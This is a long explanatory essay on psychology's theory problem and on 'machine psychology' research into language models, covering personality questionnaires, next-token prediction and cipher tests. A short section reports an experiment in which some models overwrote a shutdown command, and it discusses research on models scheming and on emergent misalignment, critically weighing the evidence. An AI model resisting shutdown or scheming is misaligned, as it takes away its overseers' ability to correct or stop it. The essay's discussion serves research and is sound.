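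The method still faces the problem of too many combinations. Even if each of the 14 features had only two settings, there would be 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible games, and 360 games would be about 2% of them. The models' predictions for the rest depend on the assumption that results follow some pattern.

In a reply to the 2024 proposal, a specialist in cultural evolution agreed that psychology's results lack coherence, but thought the proposal relied too much on data. A model that only reproduces the data can fail when conditions change, as many financial models did in 2008, while a model of the actual causes can adapt. Frameworks such as cultural evolution and behavioural ecology give researchers reasons to include some assumptions and leave out others. This is a good argument for having frameworks, but not for having only one. The specialist also warned that a single framework could exclude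 useful ways of dividing up a problem.

Other commentators regard conflicting results as normal in experimental science, where researchers gradually find and remove the influences that disturb their results. They think memory research progressed in this way.

### Do fields with stronger theories replicate better?

Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute much of the replication crisis to psychology's lack of an overarching theoretical framework, which implies that findings should replicate more often in fields that have one. The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project reported separate replication rates for social and cognitive psychology. In 2016, the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals. In medicine, John Ioannidis's 2005 study compared famous claims that a treatment works with the results of later studies. The Reproducibility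 Project: Cancer Biology repeated laboratory experiments and published its overall results in 2021.

| Field | Findings checked | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Social psychology | 55 | 25% |
| Cognitive psychology | 42 | 50% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% |
| Clinical medicine | 34 | 59% |
| Cancer biology | positive effects from 23 papers | 40% |

Most of this seems to fit the claim. Economists have formal theories of choice, cognitive psychologists have more mathematical models than social psychologists, and social psychology did worst. Cancer biology doesn't fit, because it has a framework but did worse than cognitive psychology. The clinical figure isn't strictly comparable, because Ioannidis looked at whether later studies happened to agree, and the 34 claims leave out 11 that nobody had properly challenged.

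Another, simpler explanation is that the original effects were larger in cognitive psychology, and larger effects are easier to replicate. The average original correlation was 0.47 in the project's specialist cognitive journal, compared with 0.29 in its social one.

Cognitive psychologists also more often use *within-subject designs*, which test the same person under both conditions. This removes much of the noise caused by differences between people. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.8, a study with 20 people tested twice is as precise as one with 200 people split into two groups. Social psychologists have less opportunity to use this design because some of their manipulations, such as surprising people, often don't work twice on the same person.

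Economists pay participants according to their choices, which may make people more careful, and avoid deceiving them. Either practice could improve replication without a shared theory. Economics also hasn't consistently replicated better than psychology. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, many of them psychological, and 62% replicated, almost the same rate as in economics. In the large 2026 project, economics did worse than psychology.

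Gervais adds that the 2015 project can't provide a replication rate for psychology as a whole, because volunteers chose which studies to repeat and branches such as developmental and clinical psychology were largely missing.

These comparisons are therefore compatible with Muthukrishna and Henrich's claim but provide little evidence for it. A better test would compare studies within one field. Someone could take a sample of the *Psychological Science* articles that McPhetres and colleagues classed as testing a theory, match them with articles from the rest of the set on effect size, design and number of participants, and repeat the studies in both groups. If the theoretical articles replicated no more often than the others, it would be hard to maintain that weak theory caused much of the crisis. A higher replication rate would support the case for better theories, but still wouldn't show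 that the theories have to share a framework.

### One framework or several?

The critics agree with Muthukrishna and Henrich that reliable findings are necessary but don't add up to an understanding of the mind by themselves. They also agree that researchers should be much clearer about what their theories imply. The study of perception, which Muthukrishna and Henrich exempt from their complaint, suggests that a field can do well before anyone unifies it with the rest of psychology.

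The remaining disagreement is partly about what to do first. Eronen and Bringmann would begin with facts and measures, and Muthukrishna and Henrich with premises from which to derive hypotheses. The right order probably depends on the topic. Self-control researchers need a valid measure more urgently than a framework. Conformity researchers already have usable measures and several conflicting models.

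Forecasts could help show whether psychology needs one framework or several. Specialists in cultural evolution could compete with economists and purely statistical models to predict the effect of punishment in games that nobody has tried, in countries where such games haven't been played. Success would show that their framework is useful for studying cooperation, but not that memory researchers need it too.

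To test whether psychology needs a single framework, forecasts would have to concern questions that cross fields. For example, does a majority that someone saw yesterday influence them less than an equally large one they saw a minute ago? A memory researcher and a conformity researcher could answer by combining their theories, without sharing any premises about evolution. If such combinations predict as well as a general framework, several frameworks are enough. A single framework would be worth developing if the separate theories often contradicted each other and shared premises regularly showed which of them was wrong.

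## Does research on language models have the same problem?

Language models can read instructions and answer questions, so researchers can give them many of the experiments that psychologists designed for people. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reviews this practice, which it calls machine psychology. Machine psychologists compare a model's inputs with its outputs and don't need to look inside it. They care less about how well a model scores on a task than about how it arrives at its answers, since knowing this might help them predict what it will do on other tasks.

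Many papers on language models borrow from psychology. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 3,962 papers on language models in seven leading AI conferences and journals, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. About a quarter of them cited psychology research.

### Testing models like people

In a famous puzzle, people read a description of Linda, who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, made the same mistake. Later models mostly avoided such mistakes. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the puzzles may have become too easy for these models, or that the models had seen them during training.

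Other experiments test *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know and want. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model must say where Sally will look for it. GPT-3 did badly on such tests, and later models did well. Sceptics then found that small changes to a story, such as making a container transparent, could lead a model that had passed to give the wrong answer. Researchers have also had models play repeated games of cooperation against each other, and found persistent patterns in their behaviour. GPT-4, for example, never cooperated again after a single refusal by its partner.

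### Personality scores without a personality

Researchers have also given models personality questionnaires, which rest on a theory of why certain answers go together. People who start conversations at parties tend to make friends quickly, and psychologists attribute both to extraversion. They can't observe extraversion directly, so they use *factor analysis* to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If the groups match the traits the questionnaire is meant to measure, that is some evidence that it measures them.

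Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave two questionnaires to 365 British adults and ran them about 400 times on each of three GPT models. One questionnaire covers six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other covers four dark traits, such as sadistic cruelty.

On average, all three models scored higher than the human sample on agreeableness and openness and mostly lower on the dark traits, though GPT-3.5 scored higher on sadistic cruelty. But GPT-3.5's answers made no sense as a personality. In people, higher honesty-humility went with lower scores on every dark trait, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.57. In GPT-3.5, it went with higher scores on all four, with correlations of about +0.4. A researcher who looked only at the averages would have missed this and might have warned the public about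 GPT-3.5's cruelty.

Factor analysis recovered most of the expected traits from people's answers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it sorted the questions into largely arbitrary groups, and their answers to the questionnaire about dark personality traits had too little in common for the analysis to be worth running. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions every time, which made the analysis impossible.

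*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) correctly objects that human samples often fail strict versions of this test too, and Peereboom's British sample fitted the expected structure only moderately well. But a looser analysis still found recognisable traits in the people and hardly any in the models. A more serious problem, which Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge, is that they treated 400 runs of one model like 400 different people. If a model is more like a single person, the method can't work, because asking one extravert the same questions 400 times won't reveal how extraverts differ from introverts.

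Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided this problem by comparing 56 models with one another. They describe each answer with an equation:

answer = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + noise

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* the trait, and *b* a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the question. For neuroticism, *k* is +1 for a statement like "I worry about things" and −1 for one like "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, a fairly neurotic person with *θ* = 4 and no bias will answer 4 to the first and 2 to the second. A respondent with an average *θ* of 3 and a bias of 1 will answer 4 to both. The two would get the same score on a questionnaire with only statements about worrying.

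Among 20,993 people, average answers to the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.82. Among the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with statements about worrying also tended to agree more with statements about keeping cool. Across five traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 questions.

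Most of the 56 models were fairly small and had public weights. The ten proprietary models were less biased, and on two of the five traits they were about as biased as the typical person, so the problem may fade as models improve.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), by contrast, tested 18 models with two personality questionnaires and eleven related tests, and judged some models' scores reliable and valid. But a steady bias also produces reliable scores, and checking validity with only total scores can mislead. For example, GPT-4's honesty scores had the expected negative correlations with the dark traits, even though its answers didn't group into traits.

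Language models' descriptions of themselves may not match their behavior even when the questionnaire is written for models rather than humans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits that models have, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five consistent groups. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, the average correlation between a model's self-description and the ratings was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

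*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap using human questionnaires and tasks, one of which was adapted from Asch's conformity experiment. About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction known from people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Prompting models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable, but did not make them more likely to give up their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed.

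Models differ systematically. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in scores. That dimension partly reflects how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations, a trait none of the questionnaires was designed to measure.

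### What would be in trouble if a finding failed?

If reading words about old age doesn't make people walk more slowly, psychologists have to give up very few of their other beliefs. One can also ask how much else researchers would have to give up if a finding about language models turned out to be false.

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that language models choose between risky options much as prospect theory predicts people will, and that their choices depend on how the options are worded. It argues that models picked up human rules of thumb along with human language. If next year's models don't show the effect, researchers could still keep this explanation by concluding that the newer models had improved or had seen the tests, as they did when earlier biases disappeared. Until someone can say which kinds of training remove a rule of thumb, the explanation fits either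 result.

The second example matters more for safety. In one experiment, models were told to shut down while working through maths problems, and some of them sometimes overwrote the shutdown command. If this result failed to replicate, that might count against the theory that a system with almost any goal will resist being switched off, because being switched off would prevent it from reaching the goal. But Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the models may only be responding inconsistently to conflicting instructions. They suggest a harmless comparison, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If models are just as inconsistent about dessert, the shutdown result is weak evidence of self-preservation. Without the comparison, it is unclear which theory the original experiment tested.

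Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on whether models scheme with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Nim once made sixteen signs in a row, but only to ask repeatedly for an orange, with no apparent grammar. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied the recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nobody had specified beforehand what would count as language, or how an ape that merely wanted an orange would behave. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that models may scheme, but they want researchers to use proper control conditions and develop new theoretical frameworks.

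Contreras's study did test a claim that could have turned out to be wrong. If models' self-descriptions had matched their behaviour, the earlier failures would have been due to using questionnaires written for humans. But this claim was about measurement. The suggestion that post-training teaches models how to describe themselves, without making them behave accordingly, came after the results.

### "GPT-ology" and hunting for effects

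*GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) uses "GPT-ology" for research that only tries to establish what a particular model can or can't do. Such results may be obsolete within months. They can also change when someone reverses the order of the possible answers, and this is more worrying because nobody can explain why. Ong adds that failures are especially poor evidence. If a model trained only on text passes a theory-of-mind test, then text is enough to learn to pass it, but a failure doesn't show that text isn't enough, because the next model may pass.

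A related warning came in 2026 from van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They think that psychologists have long hunted for effects instead of building theories, and that AI systems now tempt them to carry on doing so with artificial participants. Tide tables predicted high water long before anyone could explain the tides, and a system that predicts what people will do may likewise explain nothing. Their target is the use of AI systems in place of people, rather than research on the systems themselves. But the complaint about effects seems to apply there at least as strongly, because running one more experiment on a model is so easy. (They also argue that machine learning can't feasibly produce human-level cognition, but one can accept the complaint without believing that.)

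*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports, for example, that when researchers reworded moral scenarios, the models' judgments no longer consistently matched people's. The researchers had no theory to predict which rewordings would preserve the match.

A commenter on an AI safety forum cited Muthukrishna and Henrich's article in a discussion about evaluating how well developers understand their models, as well as how the models behave. The comment drew on the article for the claim that findings without a theory are brittle, since it is unclear in which settings they will replicate. The commenter conceded that theories can also fail when people apply them beyond the data. This is only one comment, but the point is important for safety because a developer whose model behaved well in every test still needs a reason to expect that it will behave well in situations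 nobody tested.

### How models differ from human participants

Researchers who study models have some major advantages over psychologists. They know the equations by which training changes a network, and they can download every weight of many models. They can also compare the same model before and after a stage of training, whereas nobody can raise the same child twice. Han and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that the post-trained versions described themselves as more open and less neurotic, and gave more consistent answers.

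Experiments on language models are also easy to repeat. Contreras, an independent researcher, collected 258,097 answers, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier questions could not affect later answers. Psychologists who want to map hundreds of possible experiments have to recruit thousands of people.

Access to a language model's weights helps less than it might seem to. *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) notes that the weights determine how a model responds to any one sentence, but that researchers can't simply read from them how it responds to a whole class of sentences. The weights specify the model in full detail without summarising its behaviour. Trott also considers the objection that language models are only tools, and that nobody runs psychology experiments on toasters. But the people who built the first toasters presumably knew how they worked, whereas nobody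 fully understands how training produces a language model's behaviour.

The disadvantages are serious too. Companies replace their models within months and may withdraw the old ones, so later teams sometimes can't repeat an experiment. They also keep much of their training data secret, which makes it hard to tell whether a model worked out an answer or was trained on the puzzle. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend writing new versions of old tests and trying many wordings of each, but much of the research they reviewed did neither.

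All those answers also came from only 25 models, and models from the same company are probably related, so the study had fewer independent participants than that. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the questions about wordiness largely stopped forming a group.

Language models are replaced quickly, which is worse for findings about individual effects than for theories. A finding about GPT-4 loses much of its value when people stop using GPT-4, whereas a theory that connects training to behaviour could be tested again with every release.

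### What a framework would have to supply

Research on language models therefore has much the same problem as psychology, and in some ways a worse one, because an effect found in one model may not hold in later ones. But it also has a better chance of solving the problem, because the makers of a model have a record of how they trained it, while psychologists can only reconstruct the conditions in which human minds evolved.

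The most important of the five requirements is the first, deriving predictions from shared premises. Someone who knows how a company trained a model should be able to predict what the model will do without having used it. Plisiecki and colleagues tentatively suggest that their main dimension comes from post-training, in which companies may teach models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the scores, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from the same company, scored far apart. A better test would be to train two copies of a base model in the same way, except that only one copy sees examples in which an assistant denies having feelings. Before giving either copy a questionnaire, the researchers would write down how far apart the two should score.

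The same experiment could address the other requirements. To rule something out, the framework would have to specify a result that its supporters couldn't explain away, such as the two copies getting identical scores. It should predict whether the difference in scores will persist when the prompt is reworded and whether it will appear in larger models. It should also link the questionnaire to other behaviour, for instance by predicting whether the copy that denies having feelings will write duller love letters. And it should help researchers decide which results to check twice. Many were surprised to discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly on unrelated topics, but they had no agreed theory that it contradicted.

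Outsiders can run such experiments only on models with public weights, and ideally on those with public training data too, like OLMo 2. Companies that keep their methods secret could still write down predictions before testing a new model and publish them with the results.

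## Can next-token prediction explain how language models behave?

Next-token prediction is the obvious starting point for a framework that predicts how language models behave, because it takes up most of their training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived several predictions from it and tested them.

### The training objective

During pre-training, a model goes through a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the *loss*:

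L = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the passage, *w*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. Each term in the sum is the same quantity as surprise in Friston's free energy principle, so the loss is the model's average surprise per token.

A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If a phrase continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, a model that gives tea a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.69 if the model gives tea 50%, and to 0.76 if it gives tea 90%. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a model learns to get sums right only to the extent that this helps it predict the text.

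### What problem did it develop to solve?

McCoy and colleagues want to study language models by asking what problem a system developed to solve and what habits that problem would have produced. They call this the teleological approach, from the Greek word for a goal. A biologist could study birds the same way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and dig them up months later, while the related scrub jays depend much less on buried food. From this alone, a biologist would expect nutcrackers to have the better memory for places, and a 1989 experiment found that they do.

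Psychologists have a version of it too. In 1990 John Anderson proposed *rational analysis*, which assumes that a mental ability is a good solution to some problem, and works out what a good solution would look like before asking how the brain achieves it. Anderson and Lael Schooler used this approach to study forgetting, which looks like a defect. They found that the longer a word has been absent from newspaper headlines, the less likely it is to appear in the next day's, and that this chance falls in much the same way as people's memory does. People who forget old items are therefore mostly forgetting things they won't need.

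Anderson's analysis requires specifying a system's goal, its environment, and the limits on what it can compute. McCoy and colleagues take a language model's goal to be predicting the next word, its environment to be text from the internet, and its limits to be those of a neural network. They then look for mismatches between the problem the model was trained to solve and the tasks people now use it for. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, which is one reason people, who walk on two, get back pain. Similarly, someone who asks a language model to decode a cipher is using a text predictor for another purpose.

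They cite Gould and Lewontin's criticism of stories about adaptation and don't expect the approach to explain everything about a model. Unlike biologists, they know the original goal, but they have to guess what was in the training text.

### Why an improbable answer should be harder

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People use rot-13, the most popular version online, to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. It shifts each letter 13 places, so "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". Decoding is mechanical, so it shouldn't matter whether "owl" is a likely word in the sentence.

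McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter to a language model. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The last factor is the prior, which here is the probability of the answer as a piece of text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the middle factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the prior would make no difference. But a network that has learned a cipher from examples will rarely rule out every wrong answer, so more probable text has an advantage among the answers that remain.

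One of their test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose that the coded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but that "own" is 50 times more likely before the letters are considered. The odds are then 50 to 20 in favour of "own", the wrong word, which has a probability of 5/7. A model that always gives the more likely answer will get this wrong every time. If the model were better at the cipher, so that the letters favoured "owl" by 1,000 to 1, "owl" would have a probability of 1,000/1,050, or about 95%. The bias should therefore shrink as models improve, and be hardest to see in tasks they have mastered.

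This argument does not require the network to contain a prior or multiply probabilities. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as an analysis at what David Marr called the *computational level*, which describes the problem a system solves but leaves open how the system solves it.

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, because their training data contains more examples of the common ones. They expected the probability of the *input* to matter too, but less, since it affects only how much training the model has had on those words.

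### The tests on GPT-4

In 2023 the team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. They used 100 sentences from a news website as the probable answers. To make less probable answers, they replaced some words with unlikely words of the same length, then shuffled the result into strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In the cipher test, they checked that the coded versions were about equally probable, so that the main difference was in how probable the answers were.

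| Task | Predicted to be easier | GPT-4 | Predicted to be harder | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Result is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Result is shuffled words | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Most common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
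| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

Pig Latin is a children's game in which "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Its variants differ only in how they treat words that begin with a vowel, so "in" can become "inway" or "inhay". Even so, GPT-4 was more accurate on the variants that appear more often online.

The most striking result was on shift ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, the one Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Anybody who can shift letters by 1 and by 3 can shift them by 2, so a test designed for humans probably wouldn't compare them. But people rarely use a shift of 2 online, so the account predicts that GPT-4 should find it harder.

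GPT-4's mistakes also fit the theory. It often turned improbable words into probable ones, writing "others" for "otters" and "own" for "owl". With a shift of 10, which it had hardly learned, it once answered with the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Ascending and descending order appear about equally often on web pages, so the theory predicts no difference in accuracy between them, and GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

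Two of GPT-4's results fit this explanation less well. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that its training text may have contained a different mix of documents. This may be true, but it is an auxiliary assumption that outsiders can't check. GPT-4 also put words like "decryption" into its answers, although these are less probable than the right words. They attribute this to the instructions, which had mentioned ciphers. That is still an effect of predicting text from context, but nobody could have predicted it from the prior probability of the answer.

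The prediction about rare tasks is also less specific to next-token prediction than the one about improbable answers, because any system that learns from examples, including a person, tends to be better at what it has practised. People make some of the other mistakes too, as when a proofreader misses a typo because they see the word they expect. But a careful person decoding one letter at a time wouldn't drop from 51% to 13% accuracy because the words were in a strange order.

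### Right letters, wrong word

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, looked at a similar mistake more closely. They asked Llama 3, a model with public weights, to decode "jogjefm" one letter at a time. It correctly produced i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then answered "infield".

The researchers thought that the model often has the information it needs to answer correctly, but favors a wrong answer because common words have a higher prior probability. To test this, they trained it briefly on a few thousand examples whose answers did not appear in the test. Its accuracy on ciphers rose from 32% to 99%. Similar training helped much less with tasks such as multiplying three-digit numbers, where every possible answer is rare and so none has a high prior probability. Adding an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge raised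 accuracy at counting letters from about 12% to 49%, but hardly helped with ciphers.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the brief training taught the model a little of the skill as well as removing some of the bias. The result still supports McCoy's explanation of the errors, and it shows that they are not a permanent limit on next-token predictors.

### A model trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1 some of the earlier tests.

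It did much better than GPT-4 on the rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with GPT-4's 3%. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

When a model gets nearly everything right, you can't tell from its accuracy whether one version of a task is harder for it. The team therefore made a sorting task more difficult by giving o1 only words that began with the letter *i*, and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also counted how many tokens o1 used before it answered. It tended to use more for improbable answers in all four tasks where they tried this, and it used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got almost all of both right.

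### Rare languages and an old cipher

No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on 2026 models, but several newer studies bear on the same predictions. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems to solve in different languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, no model solved more than 11%, even when it could see its program's errors and try again.

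The obscure languages are rare, but their inventors also made them hard on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a program in Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Rarity alone also doesn't predict the scores within this group. The code-sharing site GitHub lists 2,028 projects labelled Brainfuck and only 86 labelled Befunge-98, yet the best score was higher in Befunge-98. The study is therefore a much weaker test than the comparison of a shift of 2 with a shift of 3.

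*A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy doesn't rise with a programming language's popularity. But one of its main examples is a model that solved 2.35% of problems in PHP and 2.05% in Java, a difference too small to be strong evidence. Popularity is also only a rough guide to how much of a language was in a model's training data.

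Models do far better on the obscure languages when they can use tools freely. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let GPT-5.4 edit files and run code, and it solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the five languages. It often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. It solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with this method, but only 29 when it had to write the Brainfuck directly. The method replaces an unfamiliar writing task with a familiar one, as one might expect of a system that has more trouble with rare text, though human programmers would also rather write Python.

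Codebreaking has changed even more. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report from October in The Straits Times, describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter consists of two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, and the model took six hours to decode it. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September.

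McCoy and colleagues claimed, based on their 2023 results, that some answers are harder than others for a language model. A single success can't test this claim because it is a comparison. They explicitly did not draw the false conclusion that language models can't decode ciphers.

In this case, the right answer was also probable text. Church told Live Science, in *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, that a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing coherent text that fitted the history. Sensible text is the main evidence codebreakers have that they have found the right key. A preference for probable text therefore helps when the key is unknown, but it hurts when the key is known and the message is strange.

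*Rashid* (2026) replaced the letters of texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French according to a fixed scheme and asked GPT-5.1 to work out the original. The model kept wrongly guessing that the language was English, presumably because English is so common in its training text.

To test the newest models fairly, researchers could give GPT-6 Astra the key to a complicated cipher and ask it to decode ordinary and shuffled sentences of the same length. If it decodes them all correctly, they could compare how many tokens it uses for each kind. McCoy's account predicts that it will use more for the shuffled sentences.

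### Same objective, different computations

The training objective describes what a model should output, but many different computations could produce the same output. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared GPT-2 with Pythia-160M, a model of similar size that also learned to predict the next token. They used about 3,000 sentences with the last word missing. The two models' final probabilities for the words people had suggested as endings correlated at 0.92.

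A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The probability of the words people had suggested rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia but changed sharply at the end in GPT-2. In an early layer, Pythia's predictions included meaningless strings of brackets, while GPT-2's were already common words such as "the".

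Buxó-Lugo and colleagues criticize researchers who use language models' probabilities to explain how fast people read, and who often treat different models as interchangeable because their probabilities are similar. But the finding is a problem for any attempt to explain a model by its objective alone. McCoy and colleagues could answer that their approach also includes the network's architecture, and GPT-2 and Pythia do differ in how they convert tokens into numbers and back. However, McCoy and colleagues' main predictions use little about the architecture except that neural networks learn statistics.

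For some purposes this doesn't matter. Without knowing which landmarks a nutcracker uses, a biologist can predict that it will remember where its seeds are. But the prediction may fail if someone moves the landmarks, and only a biologist who knows the mechanism can say when. Likewise, two networks that make the same predictions on ordinary text might behave very differently on input unlike their training data. Safety researchers are especially interested in such cases.

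### "It only predicts the next token"

The fact that a language model predicts the next token rules out very little by itself, though people often cite it as a limit on what the model can do. It is as broad as the fact that humans evolved, which doesn't rule out that they compose symphonies. A model that reliably gives a high probability to the right digits after "351 × 373 =" has to be able to multiply, or to have memorised the answer. Text also contains proofs, jokes, threats and apologies, and a good enough predictor could continue any of them.

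*Embers of Autoregression* derives its predictions from assumptions beyond next-token prediction, mainly that a network will be somewhat uncertain even when the rules fully determine the answer. Similarly, natural selection alone doesn't imply any particular sex ratio, so biologists need a more specific model, such as Hamilton's, to predict one.

Companies also train models further after next-token prediction. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues left this post-training aside, reasoning that pre-training is much longer and so probably shapes a model more. The improvement in o1 suggests that post-training can matter a lot, at least for rare tasks. In 2024 they replied that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimization a company applies to a system. On this view, o1 is good at second-letter acronyms because OpenAI trained it to reason, and is still worse at improbable sentences because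 it probably also learned to predict text.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute. If o1 had shown no bias, one could have said that the training in reasoning had outweighed the training in prediction, or the opposite if it had been as biased as GPT-4. Only a model that did *better* on improbable answers than on probable ones would clearly have contradicted both explanations. For the account to rule out more results, researchers would have to know in advance how strong each influence is. They could measure the bias in a base model and at several points during post-training, then use the trend to predict the bias in the next model. They would also need a separate theory of what reinforcement learning adds.

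### The five requirements

The account does well at deriving predictions from shared premises. Someone who had never used GPT-4 could have worked out from its training that it would be worse at ciphers with a shift of 2 than at those with a shift of 3. The same reasoning applies to counting, sorting, acronyms and arithmetic, so the account also links findings across domains. If a new model did not show the bias on ciphers, researchers would have reason to expect less of it in counting. Few findings about personality questionnaires tell researchers what to expect in other domains.

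The next-token account also separates expected results from surprising ones. It leads us to expect the failure at a shift of 2, which would otherwise be bizarre, but makes it puzzling that GPT-4 did worse at rot-13 than at two less common shifts.

The next-token prediction account has a mixed record on ruling hypotheses out. Every comparison in the table could have contradicted it, but it doesn't predict how large the gaps should be. This is partly because nobody has measured the quantities in the Bayesian calculation, where 20 to 1 and 50 to 1 were only illustrations. The prior, at least, can be measured. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3 to guess the answer before it had seen the coded text, and recorded the probabilities. They used these to find which layers reflect the prior, but someone could also use them to predict, word by word, which answers the model will get wrong.

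The account is weaker at predicting where a finding will hold. It implies that the bias will appear when a model is uncertain and fade as the model masters a task, but it doesn't specify how much training this takes. In 2023, researchers would have struggled to use it to predict that o1 would nearly close the gap on acronyms but leave a gap of 45 percentage points on ciphers.

The account's larger gap is its scope. Nearly all of these predictions concern how hard a task with a right answer will be. The account explains much less about why some models overwrote a shutdown command, or why models describe themselves as agreeable. The training objective doesn't determine whether a model will continue a text as a loyal assistant or as a rebellious robot from a science fiction story, and the two would respond to the same command differently. Saying that the model produces whatever text is probable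 in that situation therefore isn't enough to explain its response.

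## Can simulator theory explain how language models behave?

*Simulator theory* holds that a network that has learned to predict text can simulate the processes that produce text, especially people and fictional characters. On this view, whether a language model responds as a loyal assistant or a rebellious robot depends on which character it is imitating, and any goals that appear in its output belong to that character rather than to the network.

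### From "Simulators" to the Assistant

The pseudonymous researcher janus set out the idea in "Simulators", a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. *janus simulators*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dates the post to September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Janus argued that GPT-3 fit none of the three possible designs for a powerful AI that safety researchers had debated in the 2010s: an agent that pursues a goal by itself, a genie that carries out one order and waits for the next, and an oracle that only answers questions.

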